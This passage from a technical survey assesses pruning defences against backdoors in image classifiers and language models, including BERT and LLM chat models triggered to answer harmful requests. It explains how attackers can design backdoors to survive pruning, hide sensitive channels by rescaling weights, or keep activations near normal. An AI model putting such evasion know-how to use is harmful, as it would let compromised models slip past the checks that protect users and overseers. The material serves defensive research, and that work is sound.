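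On the speech task, the pruning-aware backdoor survived fine-tuning alone better than the ordinary one did, even though clean data should reach its shared neurons more easily. Fine-tuning alone left its attack success rate at 52%, while pruning first brought it to 0%, which is odd if pruning removed only decoys. The defender may have pruned some of the shared neurons as well. The experiments are therefore better evidence that pruning followed by fine-tuning worked on these networks than that it worked for the stated reason.

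Liu and colleagues compared the strategies by subtracting the ASR from clean accuracy to get a score for the defender. On speech, the scores were:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

The defender does better with fine-pruning whichever attack was used. The fine-pruning paper also argues that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should choose the ordinary attack. That is right for traffic signs, but on speech the pruning-aware attack leaves the defender with the lower score.

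Fine-pruning is fast. The fine-tuning converged within minutes on powerful graphics processors, while training a large network from scratch could take days. But fine-pruning isn't guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because an attacker might find weights from which clean training settles into a nearby solution that still contains it. Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, but it would also erase what the model has learned. They tested only convolutional networks with ReLU neurons and didn't claim that the results extend to other designs.

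### Pruning a model for a new task

In these tests, the customer kept the task the network was trained for. Someone who downloads a pretrained model usually has a different task, which affects the defence in two ways.

The activation ranking depends on the data used to measure it. A channel that responds to wheels may be active on street photographs and idle on chest X-rays. The user might then be able to prune more of the network without losing accuracy, which would help remove the backdoor. But a channel that carries the backdoor might also respond to something common in the new images, and the user would then keep it.

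The other is that the stopping rule needs a measure of clean accuracy, which can't be taken for a pretrained encoder on the new task until the user has trained an output layer. Zhang and colleagues, who designed NeuBA, therefore fine-tuned the backdoored model on the user's task first, pruned its least active neurons, and fine-tuned it again. NeuBA's ASR was at least 91.9% for every label before this defence, and the table gives the results afterwards.

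| Model and task | ASR for each label after fine-pruning | Clean score before | Clean score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | Negative 8.7%, positive 12.5% | 93.2 | 92.0 |
| BERT, toxic posts | Not toxic 9.3%, toxic 44.6% | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| BERT, spam | Not spam 2.1%, spam 2.0% | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| VGG-16, waste sorting | Recyclable 82.1%, organic 11.0% | 92.6 | 91.8 |
| VGG-16, cats and dogs | Cat 8.5%, dog 24.2% | 96.1 | 91.0 |
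| VGG-16, two traffic signs | Give way 0.6%, keep right 42.0% | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Pruning clearly helped, and on spam it reduced the ASR to about the level of ordinary errors. Other defences did much worse on VGG-16. Resetting the last layer left the ASR at 97.8% or more, and using a second network to guide the fine-tuning left it at 80% or more. Both methods also train on clean data, so pruning was probably responsible for most of the improvement.

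After pruning, a trigger could still make the model label 82.1% of organic waste as "recyclable". The 44.6% for toxic posts is harder to judge because some of it may be ordinary error. A much weaker attack, which only searched for trigger words in an unmodified BERT, reached 30.4% on the same label.

These figures are also close to a best case, because Zhang and colleagues tried pruning between 10% and 60% of the neurons for each dataset and chose the share that resisted NeuBA well without hurting clean performance. A user who doesn't know the triggers can't choose the share this way. They could prune until clean accuracy falls, as in the original defence, but the results don't show how well this would have worked.

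Unlike NeuBA, the attack in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2020) was designed to evade pruning. Wang and colleagues assume that the user copies and freezes the first layers of the attacker's model, and that the attacker knows which layers these are.

The attacker ranks the neurons by their average activation on public data and removes them, starting with the least active. The attacker chooses from the neurons removed as clean accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, because a defender would have to sacrifice considerable accuracy to prune them. (These are presumably percentages of the starting accuracy, since the face model scored only about 74%.) The attacker then retrains the model on clean data and checks that the chosen neurons change by no more than 10%, so that they are also likely to survive a user's fine-tuning.

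Next, the attacker searches for a trigger that strongly activates the chosen neurons. In one example, the trigger raised a neuron's value from 0 to about 100. Finally, the attacker retrains a pruned copy of the model on poisoned data and restores the pruned neurons with lower biases, much as in the pruning-aware attack.

On a face-recognition model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95.4% to nearly zero only after pruning removed more than 86% of the neurons and pushed clean accuracy below 20%. Without the neuron selection and the special retraining, pruning cut the ASR to 10% with a 5% loss of accuracy. On a heartbeat classifier, pruning that lowered the ASR from 93.3% to 40% also lowered clean accuracy to below 40%.

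This is good evidence that an attacker can prepare a pretrained model to withstand activation-based pruning. It is weaker evidence about how such a backdoor fares when a user fine-tunes the whole model, because fine-tuning could not change what the attacker put in the frozen layers. The data also changed little in the heartbeat test, since the attacker's dataset and the outside dataset were two parts of the same collection.

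### Backdoors outside the idle neurons

Some recent attacks still put the backdoor in neurons that are idle on clean data, which this defence targets. *Lazarus, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that edits a few such neurons in the last feed-forward block of a language model that operates a computer. When the trigger appears, each edited neuron makes the model write one piece of a harmful command. In an 8-billion-parameter model, editing seven neurons out of more than 12,000 produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases.

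Removing any one of the seven would probably garble the command. But Zeng and colleagues caution that identifying these neurons as candidates for pruning doesn't show that a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. They call a neuron dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions, which is not quite the same as having a low average activation.

A backdoor that relies on very few neurons may survive this defence. In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted one in a vision transformer by rewriting a small fraction of its weights, without data or training. When the trigger is present, a single neuron in the last block pushes the model toward the target class. Shen and colleagues report that the backdoor is robust to fine-pruning.

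Clean-label poisoning may produce backdoors that share neurons with ordinary inputs even if the attacker doesn't try to evade pruning. The poisoned training examples carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so checking the labels doesn't reveal them. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), a clean-label backdoor in image classifiers kept a high ASR over a wide range of pruning levels. The ASR dropped clearly only after pruning removed many neurons, which also substantially reduced clean accuracy.

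In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) found something similar in spiking neural networks. A spiking neuron adds up incoming pulses over time and emits its own pulse when the total crosses a threshold, so its response depends on when the pulses arrive. The networks processed data from a sensor that records the time and place of each change in brightness. The trigger altered only the timing of these events, for example by squeezing a whole recording into a short burst, and left the number of events at each pixel the same.

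The researchers tested two types of network on each of three datasets. They removed neurons from one late layer, starting with those that had the lowest average firing rate on 2,000 clean recordings, and stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 4 percentage points. In three of the six settings, the attack success rate didn't change. In the others it fell by 12, 25 and 28 percentage points, but with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points over three runs, so pruning may have had no consistent effect there either.

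Riaño and colleagues attribute this to how the network learns the trigger. The attacker changes only the target class's training data, not the weights, so the network learns the trigger with the neurons that already recognise that class. Pruning therefore has no separate, idle neuron to remove.

The results fit this account but don't prove it. An attacker who poisons data with wrong labels doesn't edit the weights either, yet such backdoors did occupy dormant neurons in the networks that Liu and colleagues tested. If the account is right, the correct labels probably make the difference, because the trigger then always appears with the normal features of its class. The researchers' method of ranking neurons may also have contributed, because an average firing rate ignores timing and the trigger changed only timing.

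They also tested only the pruning step, on networks trained directly on poisoned data rather than networks that inherited a backdoor through fine-tuning. They expect further training on clean data to restore accuracy rather than remove the backdoor. The 2018 experiments give some reason to doubt this, since fine-pruning removed the pruning-aware backdoors in the face and speech networks, where clean and triggered inputs also used the same neurons.

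## Pruning guided by other signals

Pruning idle neurons can miss a backdoor that uses the same neurons as ordinary inputs. Later defences therefore rank neurons by other properties, such as how easily a small change to a neuron disturbs the model. Between 2021 and 2023 researchers proposed three such methods for image classifiers. More recent methods prune attention heads and individual neurons in language models.

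### Neurons that are easy to disturb

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ between −ε and ε to cause the most errors on clean images. With the same limit ε, backdoored classifiers made more errors than a clean one. In most of those errors, the backdoored classifiers predicted the attacker's target class, although no image contained a trigger.

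A dormant neuron can explain this. Suppose a backdoor neuron's weighted inputs add up to 4 on a clean image and its bias is −5, so it outputs 0. With ε = 0.4, raising the weights by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives

1.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = 2.6.

The neuron now fires on a clean image and pushes the network toward the target class. If its bias were −20, the same change would give −6.4 and the neuron would not fire, unless changes in earlier layers also raised its inputs. An attacker who can edit the weights might exploit this.

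Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

min over m of [α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)],

where L is the error on clean data, w and b are the weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own number. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate. The inner maximum finds the most damaging rescaling, and the outer minimum lowers the masks of the neurons that make the damage possible. The defender then removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the rest as they were, without fine-tuning.

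A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn. Wu and Wang used 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR10 training set. The table shows their results averaged over six attacks. Before any defence, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 97.6%. The ASR excludes images that already belong to the target class.

| Defence | Remaining ASR | Loss of clean accuracy |
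|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 21.3% | 2.0 points |
| Fine-tuning at a high learning rate | 3.0% | 7.0 points |
| ANP | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Fine-pruning did worst against the Blended attack, which still succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% after ANP. Part of the gap may be because fine-pruning removed neurons only from the last convolutional layer, while ANP removed them from every layer.

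ANP's settings are harder to choose than these results suggest. Against Blended, searching for the worst rescaling in ten steps instead of one raised the remaining ASR from 0.5% to 31.3%, because too many harmless neurons looked suspicious. Clean accuracy was slightly higher in the failed run, at 94.3% compared with 93.4%, so a user who checked only accuracy would have picked the wrong setting. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack such as BadNets and reusing the settings. The value of α they chose this way also worked against Blended, but they had to halve ε for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network.

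### A score that needs no data

In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that uses only the network's weights. A small trigger has to change the network's answer, so some channel must react strongly to a small change in the image. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest possible ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input.

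Computing the constant exactly for a deep network is hard, but there is a simple upper bound. Let s(W) be the largest factor by which a weight matrix W can stretch a vector. For channel k in layer l, the bound is

s(W_k) × s(W⁽¹⁾) × … × s(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾),

where W_k holds the channel's own weights and the other factors belong to the earlier layers. Those factors are the same for every channel in the layer, so the defender only has to compare the values s(W_k). Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) removes a channel if

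s(W_k) > μ + u · d,

where μ and d are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer and u is the one setting to choose.

Suppose 99 of a layer's 100 channels score 1 and one scores 4. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.30, so with u = 3 the cut-off is about 1.9 and the defender removes the channel that scored 4. If 20 channels scored 4, the mean would be 1.6, the standard deviation 1.2 and the cut-off 5.2, so the defender would remove none of them. The rule therefore works best when a backdoor is concentrated in a few channels.

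Zheng and colleagues checked whether sensitive channels carry the backdoor by measuring how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels changed far more than the rest, and most of those also had unusually high scores. They report that CLP sharply reduced the ASR of several attacks with little loss of accuracy, and matched or beat methods that use clean data.

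A malicious publisher could lower a channel's score without changing the model's outputs. In a ReLU network, dividing the channel's incoming weights and bias by 4 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 4 leaves every output the same but cuts the channel's score by a factor of 4. Channels in the next layer may then score higher, so this wouldn't necessarily hide the backdoor.

CLP is appealing for pretrained models because a hub could apply it to an encoder before anyone has chosen a task, whereas ANP needs labelled examples and an output layer. But CLP may also prune sensitive channels that serve a legitimate task, and without data nobody would notice the loss.

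### Unlearning and recovery

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning* (RNP), the defender deliberately ruins a copy of the model to see what is left. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, describe three steps:

1. Train the copy to get clean images wrong, changing any of its weights, until its accuracy is close to guessing.
2. Freeze those weights and give each filter, the set of weights that produces one channel, a mask between 0 and 1. Train only the masks to get the same clean images right again.
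3. Remove from the original model the filters whose masks have fallen close to zero.

The first step mostly damages what the network uses to classify clean images and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The damaged copy tends to assign the attacker's target label to every clean image, so the defender can identify the target.

The second step uses masks because retraining all the weights would reverse the first step. Li and colleagues say the masks on backdoor neurons end up low because the network repurposes those neurons to make up for lost clean features. A simpler explanation may be that the masks start at 1 and can't go higher, so training can only turn filters down. It lowers the error by turning down filters that push clean images toward the wrong label, as the backdoor filters do in the damaged copy.

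The defender needs about 1% of the training data (500 images for CIFAR10) and uses clean accuracy to choose the cut-off, as in fine-pruning. In one BadNets model, removing 41 neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2%.

RNP did better than ANP against nine of twelve attacks on CIFAR10 and all five on a subset of ImageNet. ANP did poorly against attacks in which the attacker controls training or edits the weights, perhaps because such backdoors are more entangled with ordinary features. This weakness matters for downloaded models because their publisher can do both.

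These scores all come from papers that propose one of the methods, so they are weak evidence of how ANP, CLP and RNP would rank in a neutral test. The comparisons on language models below don't include any of the three. The image experiments also repair a classifier only for its original task. A user with a new task could fine-tune first and prune afterwards, but the results don't show that the backdoor's neurons would still be distinguishable from the others.

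### Pruning attention heads

A language model such as BERT has many attention heads, each of which controls how much the model uses each of the other words when it processes a given word. Some heads may respond mainly to a trigger, and a defender could remove those entire heads.

PURE, a method from Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), uses the variance of each attention head to decide which to prune, then normalises the attention in the remaining heads to suppress features that come from poisoned data. Normalisation presumably makes it harder for a trigger to capture most of a head's attention.

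*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared PURE with six other ways to choose which heads to prune. Despite the title, the model was BERT, and the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks used two triggers that no word filter would catch. One was a sentence structure in which an opening clause, such as "when …", comes before the subject. The other was a writing style, such as that of the Bible or of poetry.

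Their gradient-based method adds up, over batches of clean data,

‖∂L/∂W_key‖,

where W_key is the matrix that a head uses to compute its keys, the vectors it matches words against. A small total means that changing the head would hardly affect the loss on clean data. The defender fine-tunes the model, removes the lowest-scoring heads until validation accuracy falls below 85%, and puts back the most important heads from the last round. The defender then removes the same heads from the original download and fine-tunes that.

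A second version penalizes large weights during fine-tuning. Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance in each layer, from 20% of heads in early layers to 80% in the deepest. Another strategy removes heads at random and combines several pruned models. The reinforcement-learning strategy usually picks the head with the lowest variance but sometimes tries a random one. Bayesian pruning switches off parts of the network at random and removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty.

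The table shows the label flip rate for each trigger, with "positive" as the target label.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| PURE | 34.53% | 29.53% |
| Gradient-based | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Gradient-based with weight penalty | 33.62% | 31.56% |
| Layer-wise | 37.35% | 33.01% |
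| Random, several models | 37.54% | 32.31% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Bayesian | 37.37% | 29.52% |

Pruning helped a little, but so did raising the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005. The best pruning method beat the higher rate by 1.6 points for one trigger and 0.1 for the other, and the results at the higher rate varied by nearly 4 points between runs. Pruning sometimes preserved clean accuracy better. With the style trigger, for example, accuracy was 92.8% after reinforcement-learning pruning and 91.3% after fine-tuning at the higher rate.

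About three in ten triggered reviews still flipped after the best defence. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, because rewriting a review in the style of scripture can obscure its meaning. The comparison doesn't include a clean model, so the number of ordinary mistakes is unknown.

Chapagain and colleagues' method trains on 60,570 clean reviews, although their introduction says head pruning can work without clean data. They justify the 85% limit by showing that it lowers the flip rate more than a stricter limit does, but a user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make that comparison. In their scenario, the user fine-tunes the downloaded model, but for the same task the attacker had prepared it for.

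### Critical neurons in large language models

DeCNIP defends against backdoors whose trigger makes a chat model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The method, which Li, Han and colleagues (2026) present in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first searches for strings that act like the trigger. These strings don't have to match the trigger exactly, because backdoors in language models also respond to variants. In one Llama-2 model with the trigger "BadMagic", the full word produced harmful answers to 70% of test requests and "Magic" alone to 36%.

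The defender needs access to the weights, 50 harmful prompts, 100 harmless ones and a way to judge whether an answer is harmful. The search looks for a string m that minimises

Σ H(f(m ⊕ x), f(y)),

where x is a harmful prompt, y a harmless one, m ⊕ x the harmful prompt with m in front, f the model's output probabilities and H the cross-entropy between them. In other words, the string should make the model treat a harmful request like an ordinary one. Li and colleagues chose this goal because real triggers had that effect on the model's internal activations, especially in the later layers.

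The search starts from three exclamation marks. The defender uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each position, tries a batch of random single swaps from those lists, and keeps the best one. If the resulting string makes the model answer enough of the harmful prompts, the defender saves it. Most saved strings are gibberish, such as "reach PrologueApi" for a Gemma model with the trigger "BadMagic".

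The next step compares each neuron's average activation with and without the strings. Let a be the average on ordinary prompts, both harmful and harmless, and t the average on harmful prompts with a string in front. A neuron counts as critical if both values are positive and

t − a > η and (t − a)/a > λ,

or, in two of the three weight matrices of each feed-forward block, if the sign flips and the difference exceeds η. With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that goes from 2 to 4 qualifies. One that goes from 10 to 11.5 does not, because it rises by only 15%. About 0.1% of neurons met these conditions.

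The tests covered four attacks and 712 harmful prompts that the search had not used. Averaged over five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ASR fell from 65.18% to 2.90% with the strings from the search and to 2.52% with the original triggers. The first figure is a relative reduction of

1 − 2.90/65.18 ≈ 95.6%,

which matches the paper's claim of more than 95%. The claim holds only on average, however. For Llama-2-7B the reduction was 89%, and for Llama-2-70B, the sixth model, the ASR fell from 56.53% to 7.33%, a reduction of 87%. The paper's figures also disagree in places. The summary gives an ASR of 0.01% for Qwen3-8B, but the detailed results average 2.08%. Averaging the detailed results for all five models gives a reduction of 94.9%. These differences are small, and the defence clearly worked on the attacks in the test.

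Li and colleagues also ran PURE and the gradient-based head pruning on the same five models. Both left an average ASR of about 31% and seriously damaged the models. Llama-3.1-8B's score on HumanEval, a test of programming problems, fell from 49.0% to 0.6% with PURE and to 12.4% with gradient-based pruning. But both methods came from work on BERT, and Li and colleagues mostly kept the methods' default settings, so better tuning might have helped. Safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests, nearly matched DeCNIP on Qwen3-8B with an ASR of 3.1%, but it failed on both smaller Llama models.

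### Pruning in name

DeCNIP multiplies the critical neurons' weights by a small factor rather than removing the neurons, and the model's usefulness depends heavily on that factor. The table gives results for VPI, an attack that plants its backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

| Factor | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: HumanEval | Qwen3-8B: ASR | Qwen3-8B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
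| 0 (removed) | 0.14% | 0.49% | 0.42% | 0.85% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 4.51% | 2.36% | 1.34% |
| 0.1 | 0.97% | 47.92% | 4.72% | 79.34% |
| 0.25 | 1.81% | 48.52% | 41.67% | 79.51% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 86.53% | 48.90% | 78.47% | 80.98% |

Removing the neurons altogether destroyed both models' ability to program. The models therefore need these neurons for ordinary tasks as well as for the backdoor, and the defence must weaken them enough to disable the backdoor without destroying that ability. The workable range was narrow for Qwen3-8B, since a factor of 0.25 left the ASR above 40%. The paper gives its setting as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, but only 0.1 fits the reported usefulness.

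Li and colleagues report that, with that factor, the models kept 97% of their normal performance on average. Performance dropped more in some tests. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's average conversation score fell from 7.89 to 7.24 out of 10.

DeCNIP's settings are in one respect easier to choose than those of the image methods, because the defender can use the strings from the search in place of the trigger and test whether the model still responds to them. But Li and colleagues saved a string only if its success rate reached 90% of the original trigger's, a rate that a real defender wouldn't know. They also adjusted η and λ for each model to keep the number of weakened neurons reasonable.

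The search might also raise false alarms. It adapts GCG, a technique for finding strings that make ordinary chat models comply with harmful requests, so it might find such strings in a model with no backdoor. The published tests don't show how often this happens, because they include only backdoored models. They also don't cover repaired models that are later fine-tuned for another task, or attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker might train the model to keep its activations on triggered prompts close to normal, so that fewer neurons cross the thresholds.

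### Guessing what the backdoor is for

DeCNIP can work only if the defender guesses what the backdoor does. Harmful prompts would not expose a trigger that makes a model write insecure code or misclassify letters. Evidence from a non-pruning defence suggests that this limit is hard to avoid.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. This also disabled the unknown backdoor if both were meant to produce harmful answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) of three such backdoors fell from 78–93% to 1–7%. But using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely weakened a backdoor for harmful answers.

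The likely reason is that backdoors with the same purpose change the model in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues measured how activations change when the trigger is added, a measure Zheng and colleagues had introduced for image channels. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two backdoors with the same type of trigger, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs with different types.

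They also compared these changes with those caused by a string that GCG had found. The string's changes resembled those of the two backdoor triggers less than the triggers' changes resembled each other, even on 16 prompts where all three produced nearly the same answer. DeCNIP uses a similar search, so it might find a general weakness instead of the backdoor. However, the low ASR with the original triggers after pruning suggests that the two overlap enough for DeCNIP to work in practice, at least against these attacks.

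Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, apply the same idea to pruning. As Iwahana and colleagues describe it, their method plants several synthetic backdoors, finds the feed-forward channels whose weights change consistently, and suppresses them. Planting several backdoors might make the method less dependent on one guess about the real backdoor's purpose, if they cover enough purposes.

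The table compares the pruning methods. None of the experiments described here tested them on a model that a user had fine-tuned for a task different from the attacker's.

| Method | What the defender needs | How the defender sets the cut-off | Models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | About 500 clean, labelled images | Fixed mask value of 0.2, with other settings tuned on a known attack | Image classifiers |
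| CLP | Only the weights | Scores far above the layer's average | Image classifiers |
| RNP | About 500 clean, labelled images | Prune until clean accuracy drops too far | Image classifiers |
| PURE | Clean, labelled text | Prune until validation accuracy reaches a limit, 85% for BERT | BERT; chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Gradient-based head pruning | Clean, labelled text | Same 85% limit for BERT | BERT; chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters |
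| DeCNIP | Harmful and harmless prompts, a judge of harmful answers and a correct guess at the backdoor's purpose | Activation thresholds adjusted for each model; the search threshold used the true trigger's ASR | Chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters |

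## What ordinary compression does to a backdoor

Most people who prune a downloaded model only want it to use less memory, so they remove the weights that seem to matter least, often the smallest. If a backdoor depended on those weights, pruning would disable it by accident. Experiments suggest that users can't count on this, particularly at sparsities that leave the model useful.

### Pruning a poisoned network to almost nothing

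Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quarantine*, pruned backdoored image classifiers with a method from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that could match its accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. The usual way to look for the smaller network is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train the network.
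2. Remove the 20% of its remaining weights with the smallest absolute values.
3. Reset the other weights to their values from early in training, and repeat.

After n rounds, a share of 0.8ⁿ of the weights remains. Ten rounds leave about 10.7%, and 34 rounds leave about 0.05%.

Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images with a small patch in the upper right corner, grey in one attack and coloured in another. In a third attack, the poisoned images kept their correct labels. The networks included ResNets, VGG-16 and DenseNet-100, and the data came from CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and nine classes of ImageNet. They assumed that the person pruning had no clean data, so every round of training used the poisoned set. After the last pruning step, they skipped the reset and tested the network immediately, then again after ten more training steps on the same data.

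Below 90% sparsity, clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) both stayed close to the full network's. Above 99%, the two rates diverged. One ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR10, with about one weight in 2,000 left, had an ASR of 94.49% but a clean accuracy of 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

A likely reason is that the patch always looks the same, so a few strong weights can detect it, while telling ten kinds of object apart takes many more weights. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a similar explanation for backdoors that survived compression in their tests.

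The 94.49% figure may not be due to the patch alone, because the pruned network may also have chosen the target label for many images without it. A network that gave every image that label would have a clean accuracy of about 10% and an ASR of 100%. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the pruned network chose the label for images without the patch. The result below 90% sparsity doesn't have this problem, because those networks still classified clean images well, and it is also more relevant to compression.

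Someone who downloads a model would also find it hard to repeat this procedure. They rarely have the publisher's training data, and each round of training on poisoned images could teach the network the backdoor again. Chen and colleagues did find the same pattern when they pruned in a single step, and when they used SNIP, which scores weights by their effect on the loss. They didn't find it when they removed weights at random or in steps of 40%. They suggest that 40% is too aggressive, but that makes it hard to explain why pruning in a single step worked.

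### Why light pruning changes so little

Evans and Tanner derived a limit on how much a small change to the weights can do. Let the margin be the gap between a network's highest score and the next highest. The answer can't change unless

margin ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖,

where ‖Δθ‖ is the norm of the change to the weights, and L limits how fast the scores can change as the weights do. Suppose a triggered image gets the target class with a margin of 6, L is 500 and the removed weights have a norm of 0.002. The right-hand side is then about 1.4, so the backdoor must still work on that image. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights first, which keeps ‖Δθ‖ low.

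The guarantee covers only light pruning. For one image and one ResNet-18, it held at 10% sparsity but not at 11%, although the model's prediction didn't change until 17%.

In their backdoor experiments, Evans and Tanner focus on models whose backdoor starts working once a user compresses them, but they also trained comparison models whose backdoor works before compression. On CIFAR10, a comparison ResNet-18 had an ASR of 98.5% before magnitude pruning and 98.3% at 50% sparsity, with no loss of clean accuracy. Phi-2, a language model, kept an ASR of 100% at 40% sparsity. These figures are weak evidence about ordinary backdoors, however, because the training also optimized the backdoor in pruned versions of each model.

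### The Trojan score

Chen and colleagues used the extremely sparse networks to look for backdoors. They call their measure the Trojan score, after another name for a backdoor attack. Let φ₁ be the network immediately after pruning, φ₂ the same network after ten more training steps, and E the error on the training data. The score is

max over α of E(αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂) − [E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)]/2,

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the worst error of any network on the straight line between the two sets of weights. If the two networks have errors of 0.8 and 0.4 and the worst blend has an error of 0.9, the score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If the extra training hardly changes the network, the score is close to zero.

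In the poisoned networks, the score peaked at the extreme sparsity where the attack success rate was high and clean accuracy had collapsed. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a peak as a sign of a backdoor.

But a high score can have a simpler cause, because the line includes both end points and the score is therefore always at least half the difference between their errors. In the example, that alone gives 0.2. A clean network that pruning has badly damaged could also score high if ten steps of training repair much of the damage. The method wrongly identified a peak in two of ten runs on unpoisoned data, and it failed to locate the right network in three of ten runs with correctly labelled poisoned images.

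The ten training steps also lowered the ASR of the extremely sparse network, even though they used the poisoned data. These steps changed only the values of the surviving weights, so the drop suggests that the values matter to the backdoor, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it lies mostly in the pattern of which weights survive.

### Recovering the trigger

An extremely sparse network is useless as a classifier, but it can help a defender reconstruct the trigger because it has lost most of what it knew about ordinary images. Chen and colleagues used a search based on Neural Cleanse. It changes an image x to

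(1 − z) ⊙ x + z ⊙ δ,

where the mask z selects pixels and δ supplies their new colours. The class that the search can reach with the smallest mask is the suspected target. The search didn't need real photographs, and 100 images of random noise were enough.

On the ResNet-20s with the coloured patch, the trigger recovered from the extremely sparse network had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.6%, compared with 48.0% for the trigger from the dense network. The moderately sparse networks in the table kept both high clean accuracy and a high ASR. An asterisk means that the search picked the wrong target class.

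| Network, data and trigger | Dense | Moderately sparse | Extremely sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR10, grey patch | 71.4% | 9.7%* | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR10, coloured patch | 48.0% | 8.6%* | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR10, correct labels | 9.6% | 28.3% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-20s, CIFAR100, coloured patch | 13.8% | 83.3% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet classes, coloured patch | 9.8%* | 4.7%* | 98.7% |

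Chen and colleagues don't specify which network they used to measure these rates. The dense network would be the harder test, since the sparse one may assign images to the target class too readily. But the searches give some evidence that the sparse network needed a trigger. If it had given every image the target label, the search could have shrunk the mask to almost nothing. Instead, with 100 clean photographs, the mask's values added up to 40.4, compared with the 25 pixels covered by the real patch.

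The middle column is the most relevant to ordinary compression. In the first two rows, moderate pruning left the backdoor working but led the search to the wrong class, so compressing a model before scanning it might give a worse result. In the third and fourth rows, moderate pruning helped.

Quantization, the other common way to shrink a model, stores each weight with fewer bits. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), 8-bit quantization defeated every defence tested, while the backdoors kept an ASR above 99%.

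### Why pruning idle neurons gives different results

Liu and colleagues disabled backdoors by pruning 68% to 82% of the channels in one layer, but the backdoors in *Quarantine* survived the removal of nearly 90% of all weights. These results are compatible because pruning channels in one layer removes different parts of the model than pruning weights throughout it.

Activation-based pruning ranks whole channels by their output on clean images, while magnitude pruning ranks individual weights by size, regardless of what activates them. Suppose a channel detects the coloured patch with weights of about 2, while the channels that recognise animals have many weights of about 0.1. The patch channel is inactive on clean images, so activation-based pruning removes it early. Magnitude pruning removes the animal channels' small weights first and keeps the patch channel's weights almost to the end.

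The experiments also used different data. Liu and colleagues used only clean images, while Chen and colleagues retrained on poisoned ones, which trained the network to keep the backdoor. Neither experiment directly covers a user who prunes a downloaded model by magnitude and then fine-tunes it on clean data, a case that falls between the two.

### Pruned language models

Two comparisons of defences for language models include standard pruning methods, so they give an idea of what compression does to a backdoor. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) used magnitude pruning. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used Wanda, which considers the strength of each weight's input as well as the weight's size. It set four of every eight consecutive weights to zero.

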